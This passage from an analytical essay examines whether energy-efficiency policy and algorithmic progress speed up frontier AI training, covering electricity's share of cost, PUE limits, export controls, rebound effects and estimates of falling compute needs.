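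Those models date from 2023 or earlier, and chips have become both more expensive and more power-hungry since. A newer cost model from Epoch AI describes a typical American data centre whose computers can draw one gigawatt, filled with Nvidia's GB200 systems. Owning and running it costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the chips and buildings spread over their working lives. The electricity bill follows from Epoch AI's inputs, which are a PUE of 1.14, average use of 71% of capacity and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour:

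1,000,000 kW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million

Electricity is 7% of the total, but that share depends on how long the servers last. If they wear out or become outdated in three years, the site costs about $13 billion a year and electricity's share is 4.5%. If they last seven years, the site costs $7 billion a year and the share is a little over 8%.

None of these figures includes researchers' pay, which Cottier and colleagues estimated at 29% to 49% of development costs. Including pay at that proportion would lower energy's share from 7% to between 3.5% and 5%. The older estimate still looks about right, and 4% is a reasonable round figure for energy's share of the cost of developing a frontier model.

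Suppose that a policy halves the energy a developer uses and changes nothing else. With energy at 4% of the cost of training, this saves 2%. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise 2% in about eight days.

A rule about buildings could not come close to halving the power bill at such a site. With a PUE of 1.14, even a building with no overhead would use only 12% less electricity, which would save less than 1% of the annual cost. A method that halved the computation for all of a model's development would cut both the energy cost and the hardware cost, which was 47% to 64% of the total in the four models. This would reduce the total cost by between a quarter and a third. A policy that halved computation by improving the algorithm would therefore save more than ten times as much money as one that halved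 the power bill.

### When power is the bottleneck

The argument from cost depends on developers being able to buy as much electricity as they want at the going price, and sometimes they can't. A data centre's grid connection has a fixed size, and utilities may take years to enlarge it. Our World in Data notes that data centres use only about 1.5% of the world's electricity, but that a small number of grids serve most of them. To a developer that has reached the limit of its connection, a saved kilowatt-hour is worth whatever the extra computing is worth, rather than 8 cents.

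Under such a limit, better cooling lets a site run more chips. A site with a one-gigawatt connection and a PUE of 1.4 can supply its computers with 1,000 ÷ 1.4 = 714 megawatts. Lowering the PUE to 1.15 raises that by 22%, to 1,000 ÷ 1.15 = 870 megawatts. This effect is much larger than the 2% saving in cost, and it is the best argument that rules about buildings could speed up training.

The gain should be compared with how quickly AI companies are adding power anyway. Epoch AI finds that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025. The record for the largest single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

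| Change in PUE at a 1 GW connection | Power for computers | Gain | Time in which the record site grows as much | Time in which training power grows as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 to 1.3 | 714 to 769 MW | 8% | 1.1 months | 1.3 months |
| 1.4 to 1.15 | 714 to 870 MW | 22% | 2.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 1.4 to 1.0 (no overhead) | 714 to 1,000 MW | 40% | 4.9 months | 5.8 months |

Training compute grows faster than power because chips improve and runs get longer. Each year, power doubles, hardware efficiency improves by 40%, and training time grows 1.2-fold, a figure Cottier and colleagues cite. Together these multiply training compute by about 3.4. The cost data from Cottier and colleagues imply a similar rate of 3.3, since spending grew 2.4-fold a year and each dollar of hardware bought about 38% more computation each year. At that pace, the 22% gain equals about two months of growth.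 An operator can make that gain only once, because PUE cannot fall below 1.

The starting point of 1.4 is Epoch AI's figure for the *peak* PUE of frontier sites, which averages estimates of 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The 1.14 in Epoch AI's cost model is a yearly average. Cooling uses the most power on the hottest days, and an operator has to size the grid connection for those days, so the number of chips a connection can support depends on the peak PUE.

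The EU scheme grades the yearly figure. An operator could earn a better class by cooling with cold outside air for most of the year, which would save a lot of electricity but free no power for more chips in July. To allow more computing at a full site, a rule would have to improve efficiency at the peak, which the present rules do not require.

Filling the extra 155 megawatts with chips would also cost about $1.3 billion a year, at $8.5 million per megawatt. Cutting the PUE lets a developer that has money but is short of power run more chips. That may matter a great deal to the handful of companies in that position, but it is close to worthless for everyone else.

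Researchers disagree about how many companies are in that position. Cottier and colleagues expected that regulatory and logistical hurdles to securing power might slow AI development, while an Epoch AI newsletter of December 2025 argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The growth figures support the newsletter, at least so far, since a real shortage would be hard to reconcile with a record that doubles every ten months. But these figures describe the leading companies, and power may be more of a constraint for a company waiting for a grid connection in Dublin or Frankfurt.

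The link is weaker still because EU rules apply to buildings in the EU, and most frontier training happens in the United States. Stargate, the American data-centre programme led by OpenAI, plans more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Jones Day puts the installed capacity of all the EU's data centres at about 10 gigawatts. Faster grid connections for efficient sites could still matter to a developer building in Europe, because a year saved in the queue is much longer than the two months saved by better cooling. But it is the faster connection that speeds up construction, and a government could offer it without any efficiency condition.

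### Would developers have done it anyway?

A policy contributes only the improvements that go beyond what developers already planned, which economists call additionality. At the frontier, policy can add little to the efficiency of buildings. The largest past gain came from moving work out of small, wasteful company server rooms into modern cloud facilities. Mytton observes in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the major AI companies already build in highly efficient facilities, so that gain is no longer available to them. The average of 1.14 for specialised AI sites would earn a class A label under the Commission's March draft. It would also meet China's limit of 1.2 and Germany's original limit for new sites.

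The owner of a big site has its own reasons to reach a low PUE. Lowering the PUE of Epoch AI's model data centre from 1.14 to 1.13 saves about $5 million a year in electricity, and more if power is short. Limits on PUE mostly affect older and smaller data centres, which waste more energy and whose owners monitor it less closely. Reducing that waste is good for the climate, and those sites are also the least likely places to train a frontier model.

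Chip manufacturers have a few rich buyers who already press them for more computation per watt, and the 40% yearly improvement took place mostly without efficiency mandates. Developers have an even larger private incentive to improve algorithms. A developer that trains models at a one-gigawatt site and finds a way to do the same work with 10% less computation frees capacity worth about $850 million a year. France's whole AI research programme costs less than a tenth of that in total over several years. The EU's joint supercomputing undertaking, EuroHPC, has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, which would not pay for such a site for one year.

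Spending is a poor measure of ideas, though, so the reassuring view needs some qualification. FlashAttention, a method that Stanford researchers and a colleague published in 2022, rearranges how a chip moves data while it computes a language model's attention step, in which each token is compared with the others. It makes training considerably faster without changing the model's output. A small academic team found it before companies that had billions of dollars of incentive to do so, or at least published it before they did. Developers across the industry, including those companies, then adopted it.

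FlashAttention also shows that a research result can make training cheaper without affecting compute thresholds. It lets developers use more of a chip's peak speed, so the run costs less, but the number of operations a regulator would count hardly changes. Other academic work does lower the count, for instance by finding better data or training settings, and a policy that funded such work would add to this reduction.

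Public research probably has a small additional effect at the frontier and a larger one among developers who cannot afford their own research teams. The evidence is indirect because, although the incentives are easy to estimate, nobody can observe what companies would have discovered without the universities, and companies publish too little to allow a comparison.

### Export controls as a spur to efficiency

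Some policies may promote efficiency by accident. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. If a company cannot buy more computation at any reasonable price, its engineers have a stronger reason to develop better algorithms that use less. Economists call this induced innovation, after an old argument that inventors try hardest to save whatever has become scarce.

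DeepSeek is the usual example. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, matched much more expensive American models at a low reported training cost. The company trained it on the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links to other chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the first round of US export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. The theory predicts a strong push towards efficiency in this situation.

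V3's engineering partly supports the theory. To make up for the slow links, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle communication with other servers. A company with unrestricted H100s would probably have had little reason to do this. But this technique, like FlashAttention, makes better use of the hardware without changing the number of operations. The technique that saved the most operations, a "mixture of experts" design in which only part of the network processes each token, was several years old and came largely from Google, which had no shortage of chips. DeepSeek refined it considerably, perhaps because its chips were limited, though ordinary competition could also explain the refinement.

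The contrast with American companies is also less striking than it first appeared. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the existing decline in training costs. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competitor, so he had reasons to play the achievement down. But a single model near the trend is weak evidence that the controls changed the trend.

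Scarcity also slows the experiments needed to develop better algorithms. DeepSeek had more reason than its American rivals to save compute, but it also had less compute for experiments. Whether scarcity speeds up or slows down algorithmic progress overall probably depends on how tight the restriction is, since a company needs enough chips to run experiments.

If export controls did push Chinese developers to train with less compute, the loss to compute-based governance is larger than the gain to DeepSeek, because the company published its methods and unrestricted developers could use them on far bigger clusters. The same reasoning applies to other binding limits. The energy caps that Wiesner and colleagues propose would restrict how much computation developers could run, and would probably encourage compute-saving research more than labels or reporting requirements would.

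## Whether cheaper training leads developers to spend more on compute

A better training method speeds up frontier AI only if developers spend some of the savings on more compute. Economists have studied a similar response to more efficient cars and refrigerators, and they have a simple condition for when total energy use rises.

### The condition for a Jevons paradox

Suppose that one unit of a service needs r units of a resource. The service might be a trained model of a given quality, and the resource might be electricity or FLOP. If buyers want S units of the service, total use of the resource is

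R = r × S

A better method that cuts r by 1% would cut total use by 1% if nothing else changed, but it also makes the service cheaper. If the resource makes up a share s of the cost, and the seller passes the saving on, the price falls by s per cent. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Purchases therefore rise by ε × s per cent, and

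change in R ≈ (ε × s − 1) per cent

The rebound is the fraction of the expected saving that buyers' extra use cancels. It equals the elasticity ε times the share s. If it is greater than 1, total use rises, which is a Jevons paradox. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a share of 1, extra use cancels half of the expected saving.

Energy is about 4% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so better energy efficiency would raise total electricity use only if the price elasticity of demand exceeded 1 ÷ 0.04 = 25, meaning that a 1% price cut made buyers want 25% more. Hardly any product has demand that sensitive. A better algorithm affects the whole compute bill, so if compute is the only cost, an elasticity just above 1 is enough to raise total compute use. If researchers' pay is included, compute is roughly 50% to 70% of the cost, and the elasticity has to exceed about 1.4 to 2, depending on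 compute's share.

The table applies the same reasoning to a gain large enough to halve the amount needed per unit of service. It holds the elasticity constant and sets use before the gain at 100.

| What the gain halves | Use afterwards, elasticity 0.5 | Use afterwards, elasticity 1.1 | Use afterwards, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, at 4% of the cost | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Compute, at 60% of the cost | 60 | 74 | 102 |
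| Compute, at 100% of the cost | 71 | 107 | 200 |

For energy, the elasticity hardly matters. For compute, a modest difference in elasticity decides whether total use falls by a third or doubles.

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) derives a similar condition for cryptocurrency. Bitcoin miners use electricity on calculations that have no purpose outside mining, and some researchers propose that miners do useful work instead, such as the matrix multiplications that AI models need. The mining reward would then subsidize useful computation. If electricity is the only cost and the subsidy is small, total electricity use rises whenever demand for the useful work has an elasticity above 1. In one of the paper's examples, with an elasticity of 3, electricity use rises by 20% even though the useless calculations have stopped.

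Better chips don't change how many FLOP a model needs, so any extra purchase raises total FLOP, but spending rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. At a site short of power, where the operator uses the power saved on cooling to run more chips, the rebound is 100% and can't go higher until the utility enlarges the connection.

Efficiency raises total electricity use and emissions, as environmental critics fear, only if the rebound (the share of the saved compute that developers put back into use) exceeds 100%, which is known as a Jevons paradox. AI progress can speed up with a much smaller rebound. Suppose an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model, and the developer puts 40% of the saving back into training. The developer then uses 70% as much compute as before, and each operation achieves twice as much, so effective compute rises by 40%. Any rebound above zero in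 training gives the developer a more capable model than it would otherwise have trained.

### What energy economists have measured

Most measured rebounds in energy use are partial. In one of the best-known studies, Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender compared fuel costs and driving across American states from 1966 to 2001. They estimated that extra driving cancelled about 4.5% of the expected fuel saving from more efficient cars in the short run and 22% in the long run. At the income levels and fuel prices of the last five years of that period, the long-run figure was 11%. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher long-run figure for road transport, about 32%, from the wider literature.

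Appliances have produced one of the clearer cases of backfire. Mexico's government subsidised households that traded in old refrigerators and air conditioners for efficient ones, and Lucas Davis, Alan Fuchs and Paul Gertler compared the electricity bills of households that took part with those that did not. New refrigerators cut a household's electricity use by 8%, about a quarter of what planners had predicted, while new air conditioners raised it. Households can run an air conditioner for longer on hot days, but there is little more they can do with a better refrigerator. Some of the shortfall arose because the new appliances were often larger or had more features, rather than from rebound.

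The evidence for industry is disputed. He and colleagues cite a recent meta-analysis that found the evidence too weak to assume that efficiency lowers industry's total energy use. The strongest claims of backfire concern whole economies, where cheaper energy services raise output and consumers spend their savings on other things that use energy. Those effects are hard to measure because economies also grow for other reasons.

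The larger an efficiency gain, the more activity must grow to cancel it. If a gain cuts the resource needed per unit by a fraction η, He and colleagues calculate that activity must grow by more than η ÷ (1 − η) for total use to rise. A 20% gain, for example, is cancelled by 25% more activity. Better algorithms have historically cut AI's compute needs about threefold a year, which makes η two-thirds, so developers would have to triple their output every year to keep total compute level. Few industries have ever grown that fast, though AI may be one of them.

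Efficiency gains in data centres nearly offset the growth in computation in the 2010s. Wiesner and colleagues cite estimates that the world's data centres performed 6.5 times as much computation in 2018 as in 2010 while using only about 6% more electricity, which implies that electricity per unit of computation fell by about 84%.

Time limits how much people can drive or watch video. The two sides of the AI debate disagree about whether developers' demand for training has a similar limit.

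### Matthew Barnett's case that spending will rise

The fullest argument that this effect has no near limit comes from Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI in early 2025. (He is not the Peter Barnett of MIRI who wrote *The Closing Window*.) DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had just convinced many commentators that AI companies would need fewer chips, and Nvidia had lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day that January. Barnett argued that algorithmic progress would more likely raise spending on compute, both in dollars and as a share of the economy.

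He did not rely on Jevons, accepting that most studies of modern energy markets find partial rebounds. He also pointed out that no economic law makes efficiency raise consumption. Efficiency has often raised water consumption, while better fuel economy in cars has mostly just cut costs. In his view, the answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how readily buyers replace other goods with AI when AI gets cheaper. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper AI takes a larger share of total spending.

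Barnett gave two reasons to expect developers to spend more on compute as training gets cheaper. The first is the performance effect, which makes a very large run a better investment. This applies only to improvements that still help at the largest scales, as he thought V3's main changes to the network's design did. Distillation, by contrast, mostly helps other developers catch up. The second reason is that as AI services get cheaper and better, businesses use them for work they now pay people to do.

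Barnett offers general computing as a counterexample to his own argument. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the inflation-adjusted cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew faster than the economy until about 2000, rising from a negligible share of US GDP in 1959 to about 1%. The share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper, and Barnett put it at about 0.6% when he wrote. He suggests that the market became saturated, since people can use only one mobile phone at a time and gain little from a second.

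AI could avoid the same outcome, he argues, if it can do most of the work that people do. Wages make up about 60% of US GDP, and if spending on computing rose to match them, it would grow a hundredfold as a share of the economy. If AI instead stalled at roughly the level of early 2025 chatbots, he would expect better algorithms to lower total spending once most people had the chatbot they needed. Developments since then support his premise that AI was not a finished product, as software agents now carry out tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

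Barnett's statistical evidence is weaker. He observes that algorithms improved rapidly while spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold, and he says this contradicts the idea that algorithmic progress lowers spending. The trend does contradict the idea that progress always makes spending fall from year to year, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, because spending might have risen without the efficiency gains, perhaps even faster.

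A rough calculation shows how little two rising trends can settle. If compute is the whole cost, yearly growth in spending is

D × G^(ε − 1)

where G is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, ε is the elasticity, and D is the growth in spending that would have happened at constant efficiency. Take G as 3 and growth in training cost as the 2.4-fold a year that Cottier and colleagues estimated. With an elasticity of 1.5, efficiency gains raise spending 1.7-fold a year, and other causes need add only a further 1.4-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, efficiency gains *reduce* spending by 42% a year, and other causes have to push it up 4.2-fold. Both fit the record exactly.

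Spending on compute also grew for many other reasons. Researchers published scaling laws in 2020 that implied predictable returns to larger training runs, ChatGPT's release in late 2022 showed that the public would use the resulting models, and rival companies and their investors then raced to build models. Causation can also run in the other direction, because more compute can lead to better algorithms. To separate these explanations, an economist would need an efficiency gain that reached only some developers, or a price change unrelated to demand.

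DeepSeek's release is the closest thing to such a test. It surprised investors, and the large technology companies then spent more than ever. But they had made many of those spending commitments before January 2025, and Amodei's reply that V3 was roughly on trend suggests that the release surprised AI labs less than it surprised investors.

### How customers respond when models get cheaper

Economists can measure demand for using models much more easily than demand for training them, because customers who use models face published prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same openly available model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues used those differences, across 32,539 daily observations, to estimate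 how a host's price affects the number of tokens it processes each day.

Their simplest estimate, which compares all models on the same date, gives an elasticity of 0.55. That figure is biased because better models cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raises it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate also accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, and gives 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. The true value could plausibly lie between about 0.7 and 1.5, a range that includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold for a Jevons paradox.

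The elasticity for the whole market must be lower, because much of the business a host gains by cutting its price comes from rival hosts and adds nothing to total use. OpenRouter's software also steers some requests to cheaper hosts automatically, so part of the measured response does not reflect customers' decisions. Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run, but they leave the long run open, since firms may take years to work out how to use cheap models.

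Cloud computing, where businesses rent general-purpose servers, gives similar results. Hull and Sattath collect three estimates of the elasticity of demand. A study of Amazon's early cloud service in 2013 found 1.2. A recent one found averages of 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of machines, and another found about 0.5. The decline would fit a maturing market, as Barnett describes for computing in general, although the studies used different methods and covered different customers.

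Price cuts in the summer of 2026 had a larger effect. OpenAI cut the list price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% (Willison, 2026). In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI attributed the cuts to years of improvement in how it builds and serves its models. OpenRouter customers also got a temporary 50% discount, so for most of a 19-day period they paid 90% less for Luna and 60% less for Terra.

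OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Luna rose 13.8-fold when its price was cut by 90%, and daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold when its price was cut by 60%. At those prices, customers would have spent about 1.4 times as much on Luna as before and about 2.2 times as much on Terra. The implied price elasticities of demand are about 1.1 and 1.9. Use of the larger Sol model, which stayed at full price, rose only 11%.

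These figures probably overstate the effect of price on total use. The two models' combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and other companies' combined share fell by about three-quarters as much. OpenRouter describes this as users won from competitors, but entirely new use would also have shrunk competitors' shares, and most large rivals processed more tokens than before. The published figures don't show how much of the extra use would otherwise have gone to rivals.

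The models were also less than three weeks old when the discount began, and use of a successful new model tends to grow even without a discount. The price doubled when the discount ended, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38% higher than during the discount. Perhaps the low price brought in customers who then built the models into their products. Whatever the reason, a single elasticity poorly describes demand that is growing this fast.

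Customers also spend their savings on better models and longer tasks, not only on more volume. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly steady in 2025 because customers kept moving to better models, even as the price of any fixed level of capability fell steeply. Among coding agents, the average request grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Its estimates of how much lower prices contributed to this growth ranged from slightly positive to slightly negative, depending on the method. The study could not separate the effect of price from that of more capable models attracting more complex work.

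### Spending and electricity totals

Whatever the cause, total spending has risen very fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports that the largest technology companies' capital expenditure exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to grow by 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* notes that five of these companies now spend more than the whole world invests in oil and gas production. Some of this money pays for ordinary cloud services, and the buildings and chips last for years, so these figures do not measure spending on training.

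The IEA estimates that the energy AI uses per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet the electricity use of AI data centres rose by 50% in 2025, and that of all data centres by 17%. If the tenfold fall had applied to all the work in AI data centres, they would have had to do about 15 times as much work to use 50% more electricity. Leading companies reported three times as many active users, so most of the growth would have to come from heavier use and training. The IEA says that generating video, reasoning through a problem or acting as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

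Company figures show the same pattern. Google reported that the electricity needed for a typical text request to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while the electricity use of its data centres rose 27% in 2024. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026), in *The environmental impact of ICT*, report that Google's emissions rose 54% between 2019 and 2024, and Microsoft's 23% between 2020 and 2024. Emissions also depend on construction and on the source of the electricity, so they track computing less closely than electricity use does.

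The IEA projects that the world's data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 485 in 2025, and that use by AI data centres will triple. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported in November that the agency still expected demand to roughly double. That is growth of about 14% a year, slower than in 2025. The agency expects growth to slow because shortages of chips, electrical equipment and grid connections will hold back construction, and it does not expect efficiency to satisfy demand.

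Luccioni and colleagues, who warned of a Jevons paradox in AI, argue that narrow estimates of data centres' direct emissions miss the indirect effects of cheaper AI. They also argue that business incentives, regulation and social norms matter as much as technical efficiency, and they want researchers to combine assessments of AI's whole life cycle with social and economic analysis. They make a good case for studying rebound and give reasons to expect it, but they do not estimate how much of the growth in AI's electricity use came from efficiency gains.

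Later work has mostly cited the concern without filling that gap. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) cite Luccioni and colleagues in listing rebound among the ways AI could worsen environmental harm, and acknowledge that the size of such risks is uncertain. The researchers He and colleagues modelled how AI would change energy use in buildings, factories and freight. They found no rebound estimates specific to AI in those sectors, so they borrowed ranges from studies of other technologies. The totals show that efficiency alone will not reduce AI's electricity use at the present stage, but they don't show that electricity use would be lower today if AI had stayed inefficient.

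### Larger runs, more experiments or more customers

A developer that finds a cheaper way to train can spend the savings on a larger training run, on more experiments, or on making its models cheaper and more widely used. Each affects AI progress differently, and total spending does not show how the developer used the savings.

How much the developer puts into a larger run depends on what extra capability is worth to it. Suppose its model has effective compute E = A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute, and each operation costs c. If every doubling of effective compute adds the same amount of value, so that the value is k × ln E for some constant k, the most profitable choice is

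C = k ÷ c

In this model, the amount of compute a developer chooses does not depend on algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency improves, the developer trains with the same number of FLOP as before and uses the whole gain to increase capability, which is a rebound of 100%.

If each doubling of effective compute adds more value than the last, a developer responds to better algorithms by training with more compute. For example, if each doubling raises the model's value by 15%, doubling algorithmic efficiency leads the developer to use about 19% more compute. If value levels off because customers are satisfied, the developer uses less. Matthew Barnett and the commentators of 2025 disagree about how value grows with effective compute. A race between companies makes it grow faster, since a model slightly better than its rivals can take much of the market.

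Chip shortages push towards the 100% case. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. While developers can't get all the chips they want, a developer that needs fewer for a planned training run has other work for the rest. Total compute then depends on how many chips the industry can make, and better algorithms raise the capability developers get from those chips.

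Training runs have grown over the long term, as Cottier and colleagues' cost figures show, but not with every new model. Epoch AI judged in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI was spending more on compute overall at the time, but post-training had become a cheaper way to improve performance than another huge pre-training run, and the company had other uses for its chips.

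Experiments were probably the largest of those uses. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and development and $2 billion to serving customers. Only a minority of the research money paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models. A better algorithm makes many of these experiments cheaper too, so the company can test more ideas with the same chips.

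The split between experiments, training and running trained models varies by company. Rottenberg and colleagues cite a 2022 paper in which Facebook's researchers reported that 10% of the electricity used for machine learning went to experiments, 20% to training and 70% to running trained models. Facebook was then mostly running systems that choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, which is a different business from building frontier models. No leading developer publishes a current breakdown.

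The evidence is best for customer use, because marketplaces publish token counts and prices. The GPT-5.6 price cuts are a documented case of a company passing on savings and customers buying much more. But the cuts reflect savings in running models as well as in building them, and cheaper training does not by itself make each answer cheaper. Growth in customer use speeds up frontier AI development only indirectly, by bringing in revenue and persuading investors to pay for more data centres. The IEA reports that leading AI companies' revenue rose fivefold in a year.

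Nobody has published an estimate of how developers' demand for training compute responds to algorithmic efficiency. Indirect evidence suggests that frontier developers reinvest most of the compute they save, because they don't have enough chips for everything they want to do. Much of that compute probably goes into experiments, which can speed up development of the next model without raising its official FLOP count, since that count excludes failed experiments.

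## How fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling

A developer that reinvests its savings advances only as fast as better methods produce those savings, and the same methods gradually weaken compute thresholds. Published estimates of how much the compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from roughly 1.3-fold to 60-fold. The estimates differ mostly because researchers measure different things, and partly because the data are poor.

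### How researchers measure the fall

The simplest method starts from a fixed level of capability, such as a score of 50% on a test. The researcher finds the first released model to reach that level, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. If the compute needed falls by the same factor each year, the logarithms of these models' training compute lie on a straight line when plotted against their dates, and the slope of the line gives the factor.

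Suppose that the cheapest model to score 50% used 10^24 FLOP in January 2023, 2 × 10^23 a year later and 5 × 10^22 a year after that. The base-10 logarithms are 24, 23.3 and 22.7, so the line falls by 0.65 a year, and compute needs fall by a factor of 10^0.65, or about 4.5. Researchers often give the halving time instead:

halving time in months = 12 ÷ log₂(yearly factor)

A factor of 4.5 is a halving every five and a half months.

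The estimated rate depends heavily on the capability level the researcher picks. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated how quickly the compute needed for image classification fell. For 60% accuracy, it halved every 7.7 months. For 88%, close to the best anyone had achieved, it halved every 0.67 months, which would be a fall of about 250,000-fold if it continued for a year. A level that models have only just reached has a short record, so a few models released close together can produce an implausibly fast rate.

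Lines like these measure catch-up, meaning how soon somebody can repeat an achievement with less compute. They do not show how much the developer that got there first gained from better methods. Measuring that would require knowing what 2020 methods could achieve with 2026 compute, and nobody has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model with outdated methods to find out. Researchers instead estimate it with statistical models or small experiments.

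### The older estimate of three times a year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the figure that most later work starts from. They collected data on 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, including each model's size, its training data and how well it predicted the next token in standard collections of text. They began with a scaling law:

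loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Loss is the prediction error, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a fixed percentage every year. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates.

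The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Later writers usually round this to 3. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of 6.3 to 1.8. A later calculation with updated data widened the interval for the yearly factor to between 1.5 and 64.

The trend, extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient. Ho and colleagues were cautious about this number because no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. Observing a gain that large would require an early model trained with a very large amount of compute, which early researchers did not train. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so on a logarithmic scale it contributed nearly two-thirds of the growth in effective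 compute.

Their method could not separate better algorithms from better training data, and it excluded post-training. It also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that the quality of a developer's private methods may affect how much compute it chooses to use. The estimate would then count some of the effect of the methods as an effect of compute, or the reverse. Anson Ho, the lead researcher on the 2024 estimate, later wrote for Epoch AI that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than his team had found, and called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

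### Faster estimates from benchmark scores

Predicting the next token is a narrow test of what current models can do. Aaron Scher of MIRI, who co-wrote the proposal for an international limit on training, looked at broader abilities in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. He drew a line for every fifth point on the index, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025.

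The median line fell 16-fold a year. Scher also averaged the slopes, giving more weight to the lines he trusted more, and got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. Taking other evidence into account, he expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

Each line is based on two to eight models, and the results range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with what was estimated to be a fraction of the compute. The difference does not reflect a tenfold improvement in methods during that week. In a similar case that Ho gives, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4 and used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold drop every month would be a 5^12-fold, or 244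 million-fold, drop in a year.

Mistakes in the compute estimates also push the measured rate up. The method picks the model with the lowest estimated compute at each capability level, so one estimate that is far too low can determine a trend line, while one that is too high often has no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave a rate of about 200-fold a year before he corrected the figures for a few models.

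Many leading companies don't disclose enough for anyone to estimate their training compute, so their models are missing, which can distort the rate in either direction. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case the steepest line starts too high. Leaving out a small model that reached a level with very little compute would make a line too flat. Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest setting, so some of the apparent drop in training compute comes from using more compute to answer each question.

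Scher's main finding, that compute needs have recently fallen much faster than 3-fold a year, holds up under several checks. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models often said to have wasted compute, lowers the weighted average to 44-fold a year and leaves the median at 16-fold. Using only Epoch AI's most confident compute estimates gives an average of 47 and a median of 13. Scher also compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, though it costs more to run because it writes much longer answers.

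*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), an Epoch AI study that Ho also led, found similar rates with similarly wide margins. Its main statistical method gave a 6-fold reduction a year. Directly comparing earlier models with later ones that matched them gave a central figure of 10-fold, with individual comparisons ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, got estimates spanning almost the whole range of disagreement from one dataset of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. Progress shared by the whole industry cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold. The smallest amount of compute used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold among the major developers, and almost 8,000-fold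 with small developers included. Over about two years, these falls average roughly 3-fold, 7-fold and 90-fold a year.

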